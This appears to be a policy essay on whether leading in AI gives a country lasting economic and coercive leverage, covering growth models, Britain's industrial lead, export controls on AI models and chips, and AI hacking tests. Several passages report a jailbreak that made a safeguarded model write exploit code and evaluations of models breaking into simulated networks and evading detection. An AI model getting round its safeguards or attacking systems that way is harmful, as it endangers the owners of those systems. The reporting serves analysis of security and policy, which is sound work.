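If hardware is scarce, neither side can use more AI than its chips allow. The leader's extra income then buys more hardware at a rate μ, while the hardware gap changes by itself at a rate *c*, which is normally negative. With *a* negative, and the other values in the ranges that Sytsma considers, the lead shrinks if

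*a*(*c* + μ) > βμ

One of his illustrative cases sets *a*, *b* and *c* at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows, because *ab* (0.0225) is less than βρ (0.08). With scarce hardware, the lead eventually shrinks, because 0.015 is more than 0.01, but it takes roughly 30 years to halve. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the follower, unless the leader reinvests enough of its income to escape the shortage first.

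Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on itself, *a* | −0.30 to 0.50 | Low end from how fast research goes out of date; high end from forecasts of automated AI research |
| Deployment gap's effect on itself, *b* | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Hardware gap's effect on itself, *c* | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
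| Learning from use, β | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of better AI on use, ρ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Reinvestment in hardware, μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's cloud spending to wartime mobilisation |
| AI's productivity relative to a human's | 1 to 16 times | Longer hours and assumed efficiency |

The leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, its lead was the kind that fades. In many others, its income was more than 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year.

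| Head start | 100-fold gap if investment adjusts quickly | 100-fold gap if it adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

These percentages are not probabilities that a country will dominate. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from a mostly positive range, so about 62% of the runs assume that the leader's technology gap reinforces itself. In this model, that assumption alone guarantees a growing lead. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive *a*, 1,942 (about 78%) reached extreme dominance, a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the roughly 1,500 runs in which imitation was closing the technology gap.

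The upper limit for *a* is a rough guess. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumes that automated research would make this four times faster. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. With the last assumption, he largely assumes an answer to the question Davidson found hardest.

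The model also holds the strength of imitation constant however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster when they had more to copy, the gap would in some cases level off at a large but finite size instead of growing forever. He leaves out trade in goods, alliances and war, and he assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under control.

A shorter article about the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years when AI progress is self-reinforcing and 14.5 years when it isn't. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times the follower's. A strong campaign to deny the leader hardware and slow its research prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. A weak campaign was often more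 effective than a strong one that started later.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise. By 1860 it had more than twice as much industry per person as any other country, according to estimates by the historian Paul Bairoch, and its total manufacturing output was slightly larger than China's. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares of world manufacturing, in percent:

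| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain could force weaker states to make large concessions. After the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, China had to open five ports, hand over Hong Kong and pay an indemnity. But Britain never ruled China, even though by 1900 its industrial output per person was more than 30 times China's, according to Bairoch's estimates, which Macmillan reproduces. Britain did rule India, whose industrial output per person was a hundredth of Britain's in 1900. But the East India Company already controlled most of India by 1818, when the gap was far smaller, and it relied largely on Indian soldiers and taxes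 to fight its wars there.

Britain had much less success with other great powers. After losing the Crimean War to Britain, France and their allies, Russia agreed in 1856 to keep no navy in the Black Sea. It renounced the restriction in 1870, when Britain's industrial lead was near its peak, and Britain accepted the change the following year. Britain also could not prevent Prussia from uniting Germany or persuade the United States to lower its high tariffs on British goods.

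Britain could buy promises from other countries more easily than it could get them to comply. In 1817 it paid Spain £400,000 to give up the slave trade, but slave ships kept arriving in Spanish Cuba until the 1860s. Brazil also promised to end the trade but did little until 1850, when British warships entered its harbours to seize slave ships.

Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and built water-powered spinning machines there from memory. William Cockerill took British textile technology to what is now Belgium in 1799. British investors later helped pay for American railways.

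The United States and Germany combined this technology with larger populations, abundant coal and tariffs that protected their factories. German production of coal and lignite more than doubled between the early 1880s and the early 1900s, while Britain's rose by less than half, according to figures published by Fordham University. By 1913 Germany had 17.7% of world industrial production and Britain 14%.

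Britain is a weak test of what would happen at a 90% or 99% share, since it never reached a quarter of world manufacturing. Its workforce also grew only as fast as its population, whereas a country with advanced robots could manufacture workers. But Britain's experience counts against the idea that a leader's growth automatically widens the gap. Britain was the most industrialised country, yet it grew more slowly than its rivals, and its own businesses helped them catch up.

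### Ding on the spread of technology within a country

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains shifts in economic leadership differently. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that they depend most on how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, that is useful across most of the economy. Inventing the technology first or dominating the new industry that makes it matters less. Spreading it takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to different businesses.

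Ding compares three periods. He attributes Britain's early rise more to the use of iron machinery across many industries than to its dominance in cotton. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the late twentieth century, Japanese companies overtook American ones in important parts of the electronics industry. Many people expected Japan to become the leading economy, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

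The industrial figures fit his account of the second period fairly well. Bairoch's estimates compare industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. Between 1900 and 1913, the United States rose from 69 to 126, passing Britain's 115. Germany rose from 52 to 85, still below Britain, although its total output was larger. But the United States also had cheap land, plentiful raw materials and a huge domestic market. Three periods are too few to separate the effect of engineering skills from advantages like these, and it is easier to identify the decisive technology afterwards than at the time.

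If Ding's theory is right, the country with the best AI model may not gain the most from it. In Sytsma's terms, the deployment gap could favour the follower despite the technology gap. His shorter article suggests that China could gain an advantage without the best models because it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. Secrecy could make this more likely, because a government that restricts access to its best AI to keep it from foreigners may also keep it from most businesses at home.

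AI might weaken the theory by doing the engineers' work. If a system could study a factory, redesign it and train the staff, a country would need far fewer skilled people to spread the technology, and invention would matter more. Spreading the technology would still require permission, electricity and new equipment.

### From wealth to control

Sytsma says the argument for a decisive economic advantage is not a claim about "coercive dominance". But great wealth would make it easier for a country to afford both payments to other states and weapons to threaten them. A country with 90% of world output could offer a state that produced 1% the equivalent of a full year's output for little more than 1% of its own. If a country's output were 100 times a rival's, spending 2% of it on weapons would amount to twice the rival's total output. It could also buy foreign companies and mines, pay politicians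 for their support, or pay one country to help isolate another.

An offer of money changes the comparison that a target government makes when it receives a demand. With *c* again as the immediate cost of conceding, *f* as the cost of later demands, and *p* × *h* as the expected punishment for refusing, conceding now makes sense when

*c* + *f* < *p* × *h* + *q* × *B*

where *B* is the value of the payment and *q* is the chance that the leader actually makes it. If conceding would cost the target 50 in all and nobody threatens it, a payment worth 60 is enough only if the target is at least 83% sure of receiving it. A much richer leader can easily raise *B*. But it may lower *q* at the same time, because a leader that needs nothing from the other country loses little by breaking its word. Some governments also put no price on staying in power.

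A dominant economy could also refuse to trade, lend or share its technology, including its AI models and chips. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries without frontier AI would have less and less to offer the leaders in return. They could shut out foreign AI to protect their own companies, but those companies would then pay more for worse tools and need protection themselves. Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries and later competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. A country that falls further behind every year would find it harder to reopen its markets.

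Leicht expects such countries to lose nearly all their influence but remain well off by today's standards, and perhaps even grow richer. That gives them some protection, because cutting off trade can take away only what trade brings. A country able to feed itself and supply its own energy could refuse a demand and live roughly as it does now, however rich the leader became. Even much poorer countries have held out. Cuba's communist government survived the first sixty years of the American embargo, though the American economy was more than 100 times as large as Cuba's.

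A nuclear-armed state could still refuse the leading country's demands on vital matters, because it would keep its missiles however much the other country's economy grew. If the leading country became rich enough, it might eventually move so much industry into space that a nuclear war would destroy little of it, but most of its people would still live on Earth and be vulnerable to attack.

The leading country might not need anyone's obedience to achieve some of its aims. If it could reach the solar system's resources decades before anyone else, it could decide who used them without other governments' agreement. Poorer states could still choose their own laws and leaders but have no say in what happened to almost everything beyond their borders.

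## Leverage from withholding AI models and chips

A country can put pressure on others if it supplies something they can't easily replace, even if it doesn't dominate the world economy. American companies make the most capable AI models and design most of the chips that train and run them, so the US government can make demands and threaten to cut off anyone who refuses. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In June 2026 it also ordered a company to stop foreigners, including citizens of America's closest allies, from using two of the company's models.

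### When dependence gives leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks for payments, communication and trade tend to form around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hub everyone else already uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* argues that AI computing power is almost a textbook case of both.

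One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. This and sanctions on Iranian oil probably helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

Authority over a hub doesn't guarantee that anyone will give way, because the customer may have an alternative. Let *u* be the monthly value that a customer gets from the supplier's product, *a* the monthly value of the best substitute, and *T* the number of months that a cut-off lasts. The cut-off costs the customer

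(*u* − *a*) × *T*

This loss takes the place of *h*, the harm from punishment, in the earlier comparison between complying and refusing. The supplier loses something too. If a cut-off costs it *k* a month in lost sales and damaged relations, a concession worth *v* justifies the cost only if

*v* > *k* × *T*

A supplier's leverage depends on how much better its product is than the next best, not on how useful AI is in general. Take a hypothetical country for which AI is worth $10 billion a month if it uses the best American model and $9 billion if it uses a free Chinese one. A three-month cut-off from the American model would cost the country $3 billion, so it should refuse any demand that would cost more than that. If the Chinese model were worth only $4 billion a month, the same cut-off would cost $18 billion.

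### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that made Fable identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

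The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. *The Anthropic episode*, by the French legal scholar Christakis, describes a process that came down to a ninety-minute ultimatum. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) notes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models.

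Anthropic complied but thought the order excessive. It later tested the reported technique on other models, and several less capable ones could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order withheld very little that a foreign hacker couldn't already get elsewhere.

Senior Anthropic staff spent the next two weeks negotiating with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These partners were American organisations. On the same day OpenAI said it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners, as the administration had requested.

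The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on rules for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

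The order produced concessions, but from an American company already subject to American law. By Dahl's measure, its influence over even that company was smaller than the list of promises suggests, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and says that some of the commitments reflect that work.

The settlement that restored foreign customers' access to Fable may also have strengthened the panopticon effect, because the American government could learn more about what some of them do with the model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, and it must now report malicious activity to the government.

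### How other governments responded

The United States didn't ask any foreign government for anything. Christakis thinks the government wanted the models offline for everyone and used export law because no other law offered as quick a way to do it. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing a company's production than to recalling its product. Export law covers foreigners, and because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, banning foreign access took the models offline for everyone. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the allies' loss of access "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy.

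Allied governments had almost no influence over the decision. Only days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU then had to negotiate with the White House instead of the company, and that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The British prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain had made such a request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Accounts of the settlement list promises by Anthropic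 but none by a foreign government.

The order seems to have pushed foreign policies away from the United States, if it changed them at all. French politicians across the political spectrum called for more independence, and several wanted support for the French AI company Mistral. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* described the suspension as a "kill switch" that had become real. But experts quoted by The Decoder disagreed about what to do. Some wanted a large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

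Britain's access became less certain even after the controls ended. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. Some British officials suspected that the US had asked for this, though Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, relaying the Financial Times, says nobody has confirmed it. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the best models. Later in September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before American officials had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump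 tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

British officials played down that request. A government that fears losing access has a reason not to complain, and this could be an example of such unspoken deference, which data on explicit threats don't capture. But Britain avoids public quarrels with Washington over many things, so its restraint is weak evidence that AI was the reason.

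### Denying access and extracting concessions

The June order showed that the United States can take a model away from the whole world within hours, but not whether another government would change its taxes, laws or alliances to get the model back. ECFR's *Capability club* describes a similar use of leverage, saying that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, but the demand isn't evidence that Britain gave way.

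The eighteen-day ban was also too short to put much pressure on anyone. If losing Fable cost a country $1 billion a month, the ban cost it about $0.6 billion, which is little compared with what a government might lose by abandoning a major tax or regulation. A believable threat to cut the country off permanently would put far more pressure on it.

A long ban would also do more harm to the United States. Anthropic says 80% of its consumer use is abroad, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an article from The Economist. Many of its staff aren't American, so the order also threatened to stop research at one of the country's best laboratories. Several news outlets attributed the reversal partly to fears that foreign rivals would gain ground, although The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says this is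 analysis, not the official explanation. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that the ban ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks.

However, the government made the decision, and Anthropic bore most of the immediate cost. In the formula, *k* may be much larger for the company than for the officials who can order a cut-off, especially if those officials are already in a dispute with the company, as the Pentagon was. A foreign customer therefore can't assume that its value to an American company will protect it from a cut-off.

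### What chip controls have delayed

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. It has changed the rules many times since. The original controls came with no demand that China could meet to have them removed. Their main purpose was to slow China down whatever it decided, so their success is better measured by how much they delayed China than by whether it complied.

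The ban on advanced chips did cause difficulties for DeepSeek. The company tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but failed and went back to Nvidia's. It used Huawei's chips mainly to run finished models (UTS (2025)). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban, not a lack of money.

Chinese companies also found ways around the rules. DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on the H800, one of the weaker chips Nvidia designed to stay within the original limits. Washington banned the H800 in October 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Without the newest equipment, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC learned to make more advanced chips than many had expected.

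After more than three years of controls, the best Chinese models were still only about eight months behind. They might have caught up completely without the controls, or done no better, and there is no way to tell which because nobody can observe how they would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

Cutting off a customer also gives it a reason to find other suppliers. When the United States allowed Nvidia to resume some chip sales to China in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible security flaws and discouraged Chinese firms from buying. This left those firms with worse chips in the short run, but it supported demand for Huawei's chips and made China less vulnerable to any future ban.

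### What the Netherlands, Japan and the Gulf states agreed to

The United States got clearer concessions from countries whose help it needed to make the controls work. After American lobbying, the Dutch government refused from 2019 onward to let ASML sell China the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2023 it also began requiring licences for some of ASML's older machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

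The United States applied pressure through its foreign direct product rules, under which it claims authority over some goods made abroad if they depend on American technology. The best chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, for example, use light sources from San Diego. When the United States extended these rules in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted their own controls. Each country could therefore keep control of its exports by restricting them roughly as the United States wanted.

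This was real influence on a matter worth billions of dollars to Japanese and Dutch companies. But both countries also had their own concerns about China's armed forces, so they might have adopted some restrictions without pressure. The leverage came from American parts, software and alliances, and didn't require the United States to have the best AI models.

The Gulf states made more direct concessions for AI chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024 to protect its access to American technology. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to a huge data centre project with American companies. It also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as its own and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. In November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company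 Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

These deals are the best evidence so far that a country can win concessions by offering access to AI hardware. The Gulf states badly wanted what the United States was offering, and they could comply without endangering their rulers. The UAE still trades heavily with China. The United States also wanted the sales and the investment, and in May 2025, the month of the UAE agreement, it abandoned a Biden administration rule that would have limited how many chips most countries could buy.

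### China's rare-earth restrictions

China used a chokepoint of its own in 2025. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other machines. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced very high tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

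The United States first retaliated by restricting exports such as chip-design software. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve more rare-earth exports and the United States would withdraw those restrictions. In July the Trump administration also said it would allow Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip it had blocked in April. Lutnick linked this decision to the rare-earth agreement, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, so China's pressure was not the only reason. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China.

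In late September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded on 9 October with much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some products made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, each side suspended its new rules until November 2026. Trump also halved the 20% tariff he had imposed on Chinese goods over fentanyl.

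China thus got the United States to reverse an export control, while American chip controls have not reversed any major Chinese policy. But China's success was closer to deterrence than to compellence, because it mostly undid recent American measures and left the original chip controls and most of the tariffs in place.

The formula helps explain why restricting rare earth exports worked so well. New refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so *a* was close to zero for many manufacturers, and assembly lines stopped within weeks. China also earns little from these exports, so *k* was small, whereas Nvidia's sales to China brought in about $17 billion in the year before the H20 ban. A lead in an advanced technology may give less leverage than control of a cheap material that others have neglected to produce.

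Such leverage tends to shrink once a state uses it. China disrupted rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan then invested in an Australian producer and cut China's share of its rare-earth supply from about 90% to about 60%. Japan was still vulnerable fifteen years later, which suggests that a customer can take a very long time to end its dependence on a supplier that is hard to replace.

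### When withholding models would hurt most

A customer can replace an AI model much faster than it can replace a magnet factory, if another model is good enough. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, builds on this point. It considers middle powers, countries that have some AI resources but cannot hope to match the United States or China on their own. It describes four possible futures, which differ in how fast the best AI improves and in the size of the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than free or inexpensive ones.

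In "Chokepoint World", AI progress is fast because huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains. The gap between the leaders and everyone else is large because the leading companies stop others from copying their models and export controls keep China short of chips. The United States can then restrict its best systems, and it has a strong reason to do so because they have dangerous military uses. Allied governments might negotiate some access, but the public would not get the most powerful models.

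Threatening to withhold the best model gives little leverage if the gap is small, because a country could keep using an open-weight model it had already downloaded. The best Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones, so a country that lost access to American models could still use models roughly as good as the American ones of eight months earlier. That might be a minor inconvenience for translating documents or writing ordinary software, though the loss would be larger if progress were faster.

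A gap between model versions matters more when users compete with one another. The Straits Times gives the example of an attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender with version 4. If version 5 finds just one flaw in the defender's software that version 4 missed, the attacker gets in. A bank might therefore pay a lot for its security team to have the newest model, even if its other staff hardly noticed the difference.

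An open-weight model is also useless without chips to run it, and the United States has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. A government that downloaded a Chinese model to escape American control over models could still depend on American chips or data centres. Restricting both models and chips would give Washington much more leverage than restricting models alone. By June 2026, however, American policy was inconsistent. A former American official quoted by Christakis called it "absurd" that the United States allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China while it stopped Canadians from using a leading model.

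### What smaller states can do

Several middle powers already control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think that such control would help a middle power in almost any future, and most in the futures that are most dangerous for it.

| What American AI companies need | Who can withhold it | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Netherlands | They contain American parts, and machines already delivered keep working for a time |
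| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | Taiwan depends on American arms to deter China |
| Fast memory for AI chips | South Korea | The American company Micron also makes it |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips | Japan | Japan depends on American military protection |
| Money, land and electricity for data centres | Gulf states, among others | Other countries can offer the same |

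Most of these threats would also take effect slowly. The United States can switch off a model in an evening, but a Dutch refusal to sell new machines might take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips, so it is most useful as a threat against a long cut-off. It would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea, which buy most of the machines, so the countries in the table would have to act together or risk harming one another.

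Forethought recommends that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in leading AI companies and use those companies' models widely, so that a supplier would lose more by cutting them off. Chatham House similarly suggests offering AI companies specialised skills in exchange for long-term access. The economist Caffarra (2026) objects in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that closer integration with American laboratories would make Europe easier to capture.

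Caffarra's objection is strongest against the advice to use American models more. A country that doubles its use might double the company's loss from a cut-off, but it would also double its own. A contract with an American company gives little protection, because the company has to obey its government's orders. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues more generally that whoever has legal authority over a model's owner controls the model wherever it runs. The objection is weaker when a country supplies something the United States can't easily replace, since this increases America's loss from a cut-off without making the supplier more dependent.

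Leicht thinks mutual dependence is still the best approach, but that it may fail if the American government pays little attention to long-term costs. If it fails, a country that considers frontier AI essential would need its own. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, he estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. ECFR also favours pooling resources, but notes that the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, and all other countries released 13.

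Britain once regained access to American nuclear weapons technology by developing its own. The United States stopped helping Britain's weapons programme after the Second World War. Britain went on to test an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the two countries agreed to resume full cooperation in 1958. A group of democracies could try the same with AI, but it would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Nearly all of those chips are American designs, so the US government could stop the project before it produced a competitive model.

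## Hacking and persuasion as routes to influence

A country that leads in AI can sell or withhold its best models, but it can also use them to break into other countries' computers or to change the minds of their voters and officials. Both of these uses need little new hardware, so they avoid most of the delays that hold up new weapons.

### What a break-in can achieve

Hackers can spy on a system, disrupt it or take lasting control of it. Spying can reveal how much another government is willing to concede. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, Japan asked for a battle fleet 70% as large as the American one. American codebreakers read telegrams in which Tokyo allowed its delegates to settle for 60% if they had to, so the Americans held out for 60% and got it. The codebreakers discovered the lowest ratio Japan would accept but did not lower it, and Japan won restrictions on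 American bases in the western Pacific in return for accepting that ratio.

Using hacking to disrupt a rival is a form of brute force. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

An attacker has lasting control of a computer system when it can keep changing what the system does and the owner can't remove the attacker's access. Such an attacker could falsify records or freeze payments. But controlling a ministry's computers doesn't give the attacker control of the ministry, because officials who notice something wrong can switch the machines off and use telephones and paper instead. Lasting control would be far more useful against a state that had handed its weapons and administration over to software, since there might be no staff left to take over the work.

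### What Mythos and Astra can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial systems, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

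AISI then spent five months building a much better protected network, called Zero Energy, and did not plant a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, almost any government that had the model could afford thousands of attempts.

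Models have also found flaws in real software. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says that Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra solved none in the hardest category and did not break into any fully hardened target.

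OpenAI's own assessment, *Path to Astra* (2026), sounds more alarming. It gives the model the company's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", partly because the model broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system in tests led by experts. The two companies used different targets and methods, so both results could be right.

Astra was hardly better at avoiding detection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding in 52% of Irregular's evasion tests compared with 51%. Spying and lasting control depend on staying hidden, so the recent progress may have helped more with quick, easily detected attacks than with those that would give a state lasting influence.

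### What the simulated networks leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to a break-in. It lacked the newest security updates, and one Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the network's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards, which would normally make the models refuse such work, were off too.

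AISI described its results as a minimum, since better tools, more computing power or a human guide might improve them (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

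The missing security team matters a great deal because it would limit how often an attacker can try. Imagine a network with five layers of defence, where each attempt has an even chance of passing each layer. A single attempt succeeds 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time. An AI system that can make 100 independent attempts without anyone noticing will get in at least once with a probability of

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

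Now let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting in is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

With *s* at 1/32, this is 39% if *d* is 5%, and 14% if *d* is 20%. So a model that always succeeds against an unattended network might usually fail when someone is monitoring the network.

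Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that hacking favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. For example, one argument for the attacker's advantage is that it needs only one success, while one for the defender's is that the attacker has to get past every defence. He concludes that AI will strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, and that no single answer covers them all.

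### How long a hacking lead lasts

A software flaw is useless to an attacker once the owner has fixed it, and the owner can also use AI to look for flaws. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real flaws, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. OpenAI plans to give defenders access to Astra's advanced hacking capabilities once a small group of testers has had access.

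Suppose that the leader's newest model finds a flaw in a rival's software immediately. If the rival gets an equally good model after a time *L*, and then takes a time *r* to find and repair the flaw, the leader can use it for

*L* + *r*

AISI found that two recent open-weight Chinese models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If *L* is six months, a rival that repairs flaws within a week is exposed for little more than six months, but one that takes two years is exposed for two and a half years. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't update. Many organisations won't manage this, and the NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't.

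Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, sees Mythos as a sign that the balance will tilt "dramatically" toward whoever uses AI capabilities first. This is plausible for the months before others catch up. A leader could use those months to steal information or install hidden access that would remain useful afterwards, though defenders could use the next generation of models to search for that access.

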